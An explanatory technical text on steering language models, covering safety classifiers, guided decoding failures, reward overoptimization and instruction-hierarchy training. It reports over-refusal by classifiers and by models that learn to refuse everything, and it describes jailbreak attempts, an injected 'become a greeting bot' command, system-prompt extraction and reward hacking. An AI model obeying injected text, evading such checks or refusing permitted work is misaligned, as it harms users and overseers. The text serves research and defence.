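Kanai and colleagues' method reached higher rewards than best-of-n for the same number of sampled answers. Their method uses importance sampling, which estimates averages under a target distribution that is hard to sample from by drawing from an easier distribution and giving more weight to draws that are more probable under the target. The program adds random vectors to the base model's last internal state before the logits, and the model generates a batch of answers. The program then averages the vectors, giving exponentially more weight to those that led to high rewards, and centers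 the next batch on this average. It returns the highest-scoring answer from all batches. However, a higher reward does not necessarily mean a better answer, and the program needs access to the model's internal states.

### Classifiers that can refuse

Best-of-n always returns an answer, even if every answer it samples is unacceptable. A company that has to rule out certain content therefore needs a classifier and software that intervenes when the classifier's score exceeds a threshold. An input classifier checks the request before the base model answers, an output classifier checks the answer, and an exchange classifier checks the answer together with the request. The software can block the text, replace it with a standard message, pass the request to another model, or insert a reminder of the instructions.

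*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system combines an input classifier with an output classifier. Both are language models given extra training on data based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals.

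A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for the categories on both lists. The researchers then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by simulating attempts to evade the safeguards. They also added harmless texts from contractors. When the rules change, they can generate new data from the new list.

After each token the base model writes, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the software stops the answer. As with FUDGE, the training labels describe the whole text, and the classifier has to predict them from the part written so far. But FUDGE uses its estimate to choose a better next token, while this classifier can only end the answer.

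The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and generated more varied training data. A new version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In an automated test, the system with classifiers blocked over 95% of attempts to evade the safeguards, compared with 14% for the model alone.

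The 0.38-point figure applies to one set of rules. With the constitution for all four kinds of weapons, the same improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic. False refusals were also more noticeable for chemistry questions, so an average over all users understates how often a chemistry student would be wrongly refused.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so under 2% of its flags are correct.

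This is Bayes' rule again. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the share of flags that are correct from 1.9% to just 2.0%. Reducing false flags to 0.05% of harmless requests would raise it to 16%, with about 595 flags in total. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one harmless request in 10,500.

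A developer can also send the 5,095 flagged requests to another classifier and block only those that both flag. If the other classifier has the same error rates and its errors are independent, it will flag 90 of the harmful requests and 25 of the harmless ones. Then 78% of the blocks are right, but five more harmful requests get through. The errors may not be independent, though. If both classifiers make the same mistakes, adding the other classifier removes none of the false alarms.

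### Checking cheaply first

Checking in stages also saves computation, because the larger classifier processes only a small part of the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation of Anthropic's system. The researchers first replaced the separate input and output checks with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless alone. This increased the computation used for checking by half, so they put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it. The small classifier could flag many exchanges, since a flag only led to a check by the larger one, which received about 10% of traffic.

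The final version uses a linear probe for the initial check. A probe computes a weighted sum of the activations that the base model already produces when it writes its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

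Training a probe to score unfinished answers is difficult because two answers can begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them later become harmful. Standard training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph. That estimate would be correct for FUDGE, but here a high score might stop a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave little weight in training to tokens that the probe scored as harmless, and a lot to those it confidently scored as harmful. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single unusual token couldn't trigger the block.

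When the probe's score passes a threshold, the software calls a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. On attempts to evade the safeguards, combining the scores worked better than using either alone. The probe's and classifier's scores on these attempts were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which provides the partial independence needed in the base-rate calculation.

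Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in a shadow deployment (a trial run alongside the live service) on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on to the next stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. That 0.05% includes correct flags, so the false-refusal rate is at most 0.05%.

| System | Cost of checking (older system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
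|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the new system's refusal rate was 0.05% and the older design's was 0.073%, a reduction of about a third. They contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the reduction look larger. Both intermediate designs refused less than the new system. The main gain is in computation. If the older design added the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one adds less than 1%. The new system also held up best against about 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat it, with one serious failure in 198,000 queries, though one failure is too few to estimate a precise rate.

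*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, describes a similar arrangement, in which a probe with two thresholds passes the cases that score between them to a second classifier. The share of cases passed on determines the extra compute.

### Classifiers that work from a written policy

Anthropic's classifiers learn their rules from examples, so changing the rules requires retraining. OpenAI has released two open models that take the rules as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a developer supplies a written policy with a user's message, an answer or a whole chat, and the model reasons about the policy before it gives a label. The parcel company could write a policy that permits only questions about deliveries, then edit the policy when the company starts to sell insurance.

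The models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters, are a public version of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts.

In one test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted a text as a success only if the model labeled it correctly under all of them. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger open model scored 46.3%, Safety Reasoner 52.2%, and the general model that the larger one is based on 32.5%. The scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would score 47%. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that works from the policy.

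Reasoning about every message would be slow and expensive, so OpenAI also checks in stages. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out the relevant content and Safety Reasoner reviews it. In some cases the review runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches. If that total includes the reasoning itself, it added up to about 19% to the compute used for everything else, which is close to the overhead of Anthropic's 2025 system. Neither OpenAI document gives a false-refusal rate on real traffic, so we can't compare the two companies' rates.

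### What happens after a flag

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the software does next. Anthropic's recent models often pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out different responses for different subjects:

| Subject of the flagged request | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
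| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on building frontier language models | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation, and its own safeguards may also block the request. A user who switches back may trigger the classifier again, because the original request is still part of the conversation. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something the user never typed may trigger them. Users can turn fallback off, in which case a flag pauses the conversation. For developers who use Anthropic's programming interface, fallback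 is off until they set it up, and the software just reports that the model stopped.

With a fallback, most of the 5,000 harmless requests in the base-rate example would still get an answer, though from a weaker model, so a developer can more easily accept many false alarms. *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, Anthropic's guide to its model Claude Fable 5, says that Anthropic tuned the safeguards for robustness first and that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. Some false alarms also cost money. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for certain Opus 5 and 5.5 requests that it blocks before any output, in the categories where it reports the fewest false positives.

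Fallback also limits what the stronger model can do for its users. In the Fable 5 system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers send those tasks to Opus 4.8. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept blocking risky requests but began allowing some searches for software vulnerabilities.

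According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's system card announced that requests for help developing frontier models would trigger hidden prompt changes or activation steering to make the answers less useful. After strong criticism, Anthropic withdrew the plan within 48 hours and made the switch to Opus 4.8 visible in these cases too.

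## Why does steering by an auxiliary model fail?

Steering can fail even when the auxiliary model scores text accurately, because the software may apply the scores too strongly or at the wrong point in a sentence. When the scores are inaccurate, selecting for high scores also favors text that the auxiliary model overrates.

### Stronger guidance makes the text worse

Raising the guidance strength makes the wanted attribute more likely but the text less fluent. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off for PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*. They steered GPT-2 toward positive text at a range of strengths, using two openings that make this hard, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". A sentiment classifier estimated the probability that each text was positive. They measured fluency by perplexity, which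 is high when another language model gives the text's words low probabilities.

The slope of a straight line fitted to each method's results shows how much perplexity rises for every 10 percentage points of added positivity. The last column gives the same figure with the paper's remedy, CAT-PAW, which varies the steering strength by position.

| Method | Added perplexity, constant strength | Added perplexity, strength varied by position |
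|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 13.7 | 5.7 |
| GeDi | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| FUDGE | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| DExperts | 6.5 | 3.0 |

In the PPLM test, unsteered text had a perplexity of about 22, so 10 points of positivity raised it by more than half.

Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to applying guidance at every token, even where the attribute doesn't fit. In one example, PPLM steered a text about the potato toward military topics. After the words "one of the world's first", GPT-2's most likely next words were about crops and food. Strong guidance made "war" the most likely instead, and the passage ended in "it was war war for war".

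CAT-PAW multiplies the guidance strength at each step by t/τ, where t is the total probability that the base model gives to a list of words for the attribute, and τ is a threshold. If τ is 5%, the guidance works at a fifth of its normal strength when military words have a total probability of 1%, and at double strength when they have 10%. In the potato example, the text continued with "crops". Military words became likely only after it mentioned the British, and it went on to say that the potato had fed their navy.

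CAT-PAW also worked for reducing toxicity. At its best setting, DExperts lowered the average estimated probability of toxicity from 75% to 29% but raised perplexity from 19.6 to 33.8. With CAT-PAW, toxicity was 31% and perplexity was only 20.8. However, the sentiment and toxicity tests each used just two openings, and CAT-PAW needs a word list or training data that marks the relevant words. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that it would struggle with an attribute such as clickbait, which no word list captures.

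Human raters also saw much less positive sentiment than the classifier did. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the text is unrelated to the attribute, they gave the four original methods between 0.04 and 0.16 at their best settings. One PPLM text began by describing a sad event in happy words: "My dog died when I gave him a wonderful surprise gift!"

### Weaker guidance can leave a habit in place

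Weak steering can protect fluency, but it may leave a base model's strong habits in place. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. The user prefers neutral replies, so the reward is 2 for a neutral reply and 1 for a left-leaning one. With β = 1, the tilted distribution still gives the left-leaning reply a 77% probability. The reward ranks the replies correctly, but the difference in reward is too small to overcome the habit.

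Rewards of 3 and 0 would raise the neutral reply to 69%. Exaggerating rewards without limit would push the model too far from its normal behavior, so Wang, Lin and colleagues restrict them to a range from 0 to B. They prove that the user then does best if every answer whose true reward is above a threshold gets B and every answer below it gets 0. The best threshold equals the steered model's average true reward when that threshold is used. In practice they replace the jump with a smooth curve, because a small scoring error near the threshold could otherwise change the reward from 0 to B.

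They applied this to Controlled Decoding and to ARGS, a method that runs a reward model on each likely next token. The average reward rose in all six comparisons they report. GPT-4 judged the new answers at least as good as those from the original methods in about 67% of cases. That figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

### Unfinished text is hard to score

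ARGS has the reward model score an unfinished answer as if it were complete. Controlled Decoding uses a value function, which should do better because it learns from unfinished text, but the function's predictions were of little use when Wang, Lin and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3 8B.

They trained the value function on the scores that a reward model called Skywork-Llama gave to 100,000 of the model's answers, 10 for each of 10,000 prompts. They then steered the answers to 1,000 test prompts. The average reward fell quickly as the guidance strength grew, and noticeably even at low strengths.

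They next scored the same answers with another reward model, UltraRM, and trained a new value function. The sharp decline disappeared, but the largest gain was 0.06, which they could not distinguish from noise. Doubling the training data didn't help, nor did trying other learning rates and network designs.

The same procedure worked on Qwen3 8B, raising the average reward from 2.76 to 3.09 on one dataset and from 2.95 to 3.10 on another. ARGS also worked on Llama-3, raising the reward from −0.24 to 1.87 with the Skywork-Llama model. Skywork-Llama's scores were therefore informative enough to steer by, and the failure came from predicting them from unfinished text. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that Llama-3's answers to the test prompts differed too much from its answers to the training prompts. They did not test this explanation, and the failure may be specific to this model and their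 implementation.

Another difficulty is built into the method, because the value function predicts how an answer will turn out if the base model finishes it alone, but the steered model finishes it instead. Suppose that, without steering, a certain opening usually leads the parcel bot to a rude reply. The value function gives that opening a low score, even if later guidance would have kept the reply polite.

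Scoring candidates directly with a reward model avoids the prediction step, but it is slow. In one test, ARGS took about 30 seconds per answer with 10 candidates per token and 55 seconds with 20. The extra candidates did not increase the reward.

### The expert may be unsure

A steering method that compares two models' probabilities can fail to account for whether the expert model has learned anything relevant to the current text. *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in CoSec+, a method for writing more secure code. In CoSec+, a small expert model with security training proposes each next token. CoSec+ accepts the token if the base model's probability for it is more than 0.3 times the expert's, and otherwise samples a token from the base model.

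Suppose the base model gives the proposed token a probability of 0.1. If the expert gives it 0.9, the ratio of the base model's probability to the expert's is 0.11, and the software rejects the token. If the expert gives it 0.05, the ratio is 2, and the software accepts it. For a given base probability, the software is more likely to accept a token when the expert gives it a lower probability.

In the extreme case, the expert gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability, so it proposes one at random. The software accepts the proposed token if the base model gives it a probability above 0.3/50,000, or six in a million. If the base model strongly favors one token, few others pass even this low threshold, so there is little harm. The risk is greatest when both models are uncertain, which Hu and colleagues expect with unfamiliar code.

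CoGATE therefore checks the expert's confidence before it considers a proposal. One version requires the expert's highest token probability to exceed a threshold. The other uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the expert spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. If the expert fails the check, the base model chooses the token alone.

Hu and colleagues tested both versions on CWEval, a set of programming tasks that checks whether a program works and is free of a particular security flaw. The table gives the percentage success rate with ten attempts per task, using the entropy version of CoGATE.

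| Base model | No steering | CoSec+ | CoGATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2.7B | 27.5 | 30.8 | 33.1 |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 34.6 | 36.8 | 44.4 |
| StarCoder 1B | 27.9 | 31.0 | 33.3 |
| StarCoder 7B | 29.6 | 32.8 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 30.2 | 33.4 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 41.0 | 44.2 | 56.8 |

CoSec+ improved on the base model in every row, so its rule often works despite the flaw. These results are for a sampling temperature of 0.6, and higher temperatures spread probability more evenly over the tokens. At 1.0, CoSec+ did slightly worse than no steering for three of the six models, while CoGATE was at least 7 points better than no steering for all six. We would expect this if unsure experts cause the damage.

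Hu and colleagues also examined single interventions in programs written by StarCoder 7B. They generated 25 continuations with the expert's influence and 25 without it. With a confidence threshold of 0.1, the expert's interventions made a correct and secure program less likely. The interventions helped most with a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7, and the expert had almost no influence with a threshold above 0.9.

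CoGATE didn't do best on every test. On a test of security flaws that the expert's training had covered, 37.7% of StarCoder 1B's programs were secure with the entropy version of CoGATE, compared with 56.4% with CoSec+ and 40.9% without steering. The comparison on CWEval gives CoGATE some advantage, because Hu and colleagues chose its threshold to maximize the CWEval score on a separate set of development tasks but left the acceptance threshold of CoSec+ at its default.

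They argue that DExperts and FUDGE have the same blind spot, but their proof covers only the acceptance rule of CoSec+. In DExperts, if the expert and anti-expert both spread their probability evenly, their difference is close to zero and the base model's probabilities hardly change. DExperts is still vulnerable when the two models differ for reasons unrelated to the attribute.

### Intervening only when an answer looks unsafe

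Guidance can also damage an answer that needed no steering. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid this. The method samples a token from the base model, and a value function estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe. If the estimate meets a threshold, the method keeps the token; otherwise it samples another. If every candidate in a batch fails, it uses the one with the highest estimate. Tokens that pass keep their relative probabilities, whereas Controlled Decoding reweights all tokens.

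The threshold c limits how often the filter interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway. If the base model answers a prompt safely with probability p, and the value function is exact, the share of safe answers affected is at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p.

For a prompt with p = 0.95, the limit is 5.3% with c = 0.5 and 21% with c = 0.8.

The proof divides the probability of the text so far among unsafe answers by its probability among safe ones. This ratio starts at 1, and its average over safe answers stays at 1 as the text grows. Since the ratio is also never negative, Ville's inequality limits the probability that it ever reaches k in a safe answer to 1/k. Bayes' rule gives the value of k at which the estimated safety falls to c, and 1/k for that value is the limit above.

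A real value function makes errors, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. Einbinder and colleagues therefore use a separate set of safe answers to choose c so that the filter changes at most a desired share of them.

Errors in the estimates also affect exponential reweighting and filtering differently. If every estimate is within 0.1 of the true value, errors can shift up to 46% of the probability to other tokens under exponential reweighting with λ = 10. The same errors change a filter's results only if a candidate's true value is within 0.1 of the threshold. If many candidates are that close, the filter can be less reliable than reweighting.

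An experiment tested this by adding random noise to the estimates. The table shows the percentage of harmless answers. "Heavy noise" means noise with twice the standard deviation of the estimates.

| Dataset | No steering | Controlled Decoding | Controlled Decoding, heavy noise | Filter | Filter, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 90.5 | 89.0 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |
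| BeaverTails | 86 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 92.5 | 89.5 |

The filter did better in 14 of 15 comparisons across five noise levels, but the standard errors are about 2 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The large gap on PKU-SafeRLHF is more convincing. However, the filter's settings allowed it to change up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe answers on the three datasets, in the order of the table. Controlled Decoding ran at a guidance strength of 0.2, the lowest the researchers used in their main experiments. They chose these settings to make the two methods comparable under their theory, but the results don't show that a filter can achieve this level of safety while rarely interfering.

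Across a range of settings in the main experiments, the filter's answers stayed closer to the base model's than the other methods' answers did at similar levels of safety. They were about as helpful or slightly more helpful.

### A higher score can mean a worse answer

The more thoroughly a system searches for high-scoring answers, the more often it finds ones that the scorer overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

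Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a "gold" reward model that took the place of human judges. They used its judgments to train other reward models, the proxies, and then selected answers by proxy score. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The constant α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance.

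If α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n gives a gain of 0.72 with 16 answers, a peak of 0.80 with about 147, and 0.65 with 10,000. A developer who stops at 16 answers therefore gets 90% of the possible gain. Because the divergence grows so slowly with n, losing the whole gain would take about 24 million answers.

The peak is hard to detect from the proxy's own score. When Gao and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the proxy scores, β was much lower, so these scores kept rising for longer. Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which let the researchers predict the peak for proxies of different sizes.

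*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under conditions that best-of-n meets, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. A developer therefore has at most one peak to look for, but needs a measure of quality other than the proxy to find it.

More training data raises the peak gold score, but with diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes experiments with 600 to 300,000 preference comparisons and up to 8,192 sampled answers. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from the smallest dataset to the largest, which is 500 times the size, would increase the gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992,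 so the exact form of the curve remains uncertain.

The decline also appears on problems with a checkable answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rose and then fell as best-of-n sampled more answers. To correct this, the paper trains another model to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. A large prediction error means that an answer is unusual, so the method lowers its score. With this correction, accuracy kept improving as n grew.

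Guided decoding can fail in the same way. When Wang, Lin and colleagues increased the strength of ARGS on Qwen3 8B, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 judged fewer than 40% of the answers to be at least as good as unsteered ones. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented this decline but lowered the average reward. A cap can also hide real differences between good answers, and it lowered the average reward in one of their tests with Controlled Decoding too.

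Reward models also differ in which answers they rank highest. Wang, Lin and colleagues had two reward models, UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen, rank the same ten answers to each prompt. The models ordered 40% of the pairs of answers differently, where random rankings would differ on 50%, and they ranked the same answer first for only 20% of the prompts. People's preferences differ too, so this doesn't show that either model is wrong. But an answer that one model selects may not be the best by another standard.

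Adding a safety classifier doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a system that samples several answers, removes those a classifier judges unsafe, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. Suppose 10% of answers are unsafe and the classifier misses 5% of those, so 0.5% of all answers are unsafe but pass the filter. If these always get the highest reward, best-of-64 will return an unsafe answer 27% of the time.

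### Errors in the training labels

Tests of steering can miss errors that the auxiliary model and the judge share. Einbinder and colleagues used Llama-3.1 8B both to label the answers for training their value function and to judge whether the steered answers were harmless. If Llama consistently labels one kind of harmful answer as safe, the value function will learn the error and the evaluation won't reveal it.

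Human labels can cause the same problem, and it can mostly affect text about particular groups. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 10% of harmless comments that name a certain religion as toxic, but only 1% of other harmless comments. A classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly will give harmless text a 90% chance of being non-toxic if it names the religion and 99% if it doesn't.

Now suppose the base model would name the religion next with a probability of 10%, and every possible continuation is harmless. Bayes' rule with λ = 1 lowers this probability to 9.2%. DExperts with α = 1 lowers it to 1% because it uses the odds of a non-toxic label instead of the probability. These odds are 9 to 1 for naming the religion and 99 to 1 for other continuations. The steered model would almost stop mentioning the religion, although none of the text was toxic. Steering would still appear to reduce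 toxicity in a test that uses a classifier trained on the same labels, with the average score falling from 1.9% to 1.1%.

Classifiers that read long transcripts can also miss events near the end. According to SAN's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense*, Anthropic researchers reported in May 2026 that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often when those actions came late in a long interaction.

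## How does a system prompt steer a model, and what gives it authority?

A system prompt steers a model by becoming part of the text from which the model predicts its reply. The developer only needs to be able to add text to the input, without an auxiliary model or access to the next-token probabilities. Models usually give this text priority over a user's messages because they learned to do so in training, but nothing in the software guarantees that they will.

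### From prompt to token sequence

A language model takes a single sequence of tokens, but a chat has several participants. Chat software therefore joins their messages with a chat template, a fixed pattern that puts role markers around each message. The markers are special tokens that let the model tell the types of message apart, as Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. When a customer writes to the parcel bot, the model receives these pieces in this order, as one sequence:

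| Piece of the sequence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens the system message | Chat software |
| "Be polite and discuss only deliveries." | Parcel company |
| Markers that close the system message and open the user's | Chat software |
| "Where is my parcel?" | Customer |
| Markers that close the user's message and open the reply | Chat software |

The model continues the sequence from the last marker, and the software shows the customer only this continuation. When the customer writes again, the software adds the new message and runs the model on the longer sequence, which still begins with the company's instruction.

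The model conditions on the system prompt as it does on any other text. The next token v has probability P(v | s), where s includes the company's sentence, the customer's question and all the markers, with no separate term for the company's instructions. If those instructions count for more than the customer's, it is because training has made the model treat text after a system marker differently.

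In a computer, the core of the operating system, called the kernel, can do things that ordinary programs can't, and the hardware enforces this difference whatever a program contains. Wallace and colleagues compared the language models of 2024 to a computer that runs every program with the kernel's privileges. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the precedence of system prompts as "not directly programmed but learned", so it can fail through ordinary errors as well as deliberate manipulation.

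One of their tests moved checkable task requirements, such as a required format, from the user's message to the system message. Models that followed the requirements in the user's message did not always follow them in the system message. This shows that following a system message depends on learning, even for models that already follow the same instructions from users.

### Which instruction should win

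Developers must decide on an order of priority before they can train a model to respect it. OpenAI sets out its order in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) calls the order a chain of command and gives every instruction a level of authority.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What overrides them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nothing |
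| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in system messages | Root |
| Developer | The company that builds the application | Root and system |
| User | The person using it | All the levels above |
| Guideline | The Model Spec | Any instruction from a developer or user, and also context |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, the model's own earlier replies | The model should ignore instructions here unless a higher level allows them |

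In this scheme, the parcel company's system prompt is a developer message, because OpenAI reserves system messages for itself. Wallace and colleagues had earlier used "system message" for the developer's text. The Model Spec also includes defaults at the developer and user levels, which developers or users can change by explicit request.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI, turn the order into a formula in *IH-Challenge*. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, starting with the highest. Then

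Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any reply in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

The company's instruction limits the bot to polite replies about deliveries. If the customer asks for an answer in Spanish, the request narrows these to the ones in Spanish. If the customer asks the bot to swear at him, no polite reply can satisfy the request, so the bot doesn't follow it.

Taken literally, the formula is too blunt because it accepts or drops all of a role's requests together. A customer who asks for an answer in Spanish and a pizza recipe would get neither. The Model Spec avoids this by having the model judge each instruction separately. Under the Spec, when two messages at the same level conflict, the later one normally replaces the earlier one, so the customer can switch back to English.

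Many conflicts between instructions depend on the purpose of the higher-priority one. Asking a car dealer's bot to explain the Navier-Stokes equation doesn't contradict the sentence "you are a car salesman bot", but Wallace and colleagues count it as a request the bot should not follow. Under the Model Spec, a model should consider an instruction's implied intent as well as its wording. People can reasonably disagree about that intent, for example about whether a parcel customer's question about customs duty counts as a question about deliveries.

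OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, but the chain of command is fundamentally the same, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The principle that the model should control and report the side effects of its actions moved from the root level to the user level. thezvi contrasts the document's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. But OpenAI and Anthropic both set baseline rules and let developers add their own instructions within those limits, as *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) explains.

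### Training a model to respect the order

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. In the first kind, the instructions are compatible. A language model wrote a request, such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", and split it into parts: write a poem, use Spanish, use 20 lines. The researchers placed the parts at different levels, such as one in the system message and another in the user's message. The target answer was the one the model would give if the whole request were in the system message. A model can learn from such examples to combine instructions from several sources.

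In the second kind, the instructions conflict, and the target is usually the answer the model would have given without the lower-priority instruction. For example, one system message asked for the main verbs in a text, and the text contained a command to become a greeting bot and output only a greeting. The correct answer was a list of the verbs in that command. When the model can't sensibly proceed, the target is a refusal.

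Both kinds are necessary because a model could avoid ever breaking a system prompt by ignoring every user. For the same reason, the researchers taught the model to refuse requests to recite its system message but to answer simple questions about it, such as whether it had a browser. After training, the model resisted attempts to extract the system message 63% better. It also resisted attempts to evade its safety training over 30% better, although the new training data contained no examples of such attempts. But it sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

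Later work used more realistic or detailed hierarchies. Mu and colleagues collected 1,850 system prompts that people had written for real assistants, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write user messages that agreed or conflicted with their rules. One prompt described a duck called Carlos that may only quack and act like a duck. A compatible message asked for his name, and a conflicting one ordered him to speak English. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spreads instructions over five levels. It includes 2,000 examples that split a single request across the levels to teach the model that a lower-level instruction may legitimately add detail.

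OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning and names three ways this can go wrong. The model may fail because the task is too hard, which teaches it nothing about priorities. A language model acting as judge may give the wrong reward. The model being trained may also find a shortcut, such as refusing everything.

Guo and colleagues designed their tasks to avoid these problems. Each task has a simple high-priority instruction, such as to answer only "Yes" or "No", and a lower-priority message meant to make the model break it. A short Python program checks whether the reply satisfies the high-priority instruction. It doesn't measure how helpful the reply is otherwise.

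During training, another language model writes each conflicting message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, checks whether the reply passes, and revises the message. The model being trained then writes several replies to the final message, and the training step raises the probability of those that pass. As this model gets better at following its instructions, the messages that still succeed become harder to resist.

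To discourage refusals, Guo and colleagues added harmless requests that look forbidden. In one, the high-priority message contains a password and states that it is not confidential, so a refusal to reveal it counts as a failure. They also trained a version of the model without these tasks:

| Average score | With the harmless requests | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the higher-priority instruction | 94.1% | 95.7% |
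| Not refusing harmless requests | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Helpfulness in safety tests | 77.3% | 61.3% |

The version without the harmless requests looks slightly better if we only measure obedience to the hierarchy, but it is much less useful.

The model, GPT-5 Mini, averaged 84.1% on the first measure before training. The improvement extended to tasks that a short program can't check. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The success rate rose from 83% to 95% in conflicts between developers and users, which matter most to the parcel company, but stayed at 86% in conflicts between system and developer messages.

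In OpenAI's other results, published under the heading "No capability regressions", scores on science and mathematics tests held steady. But the share of chat answers that beat those of an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for user preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The training apparently made ordinary answers a little less appealing.

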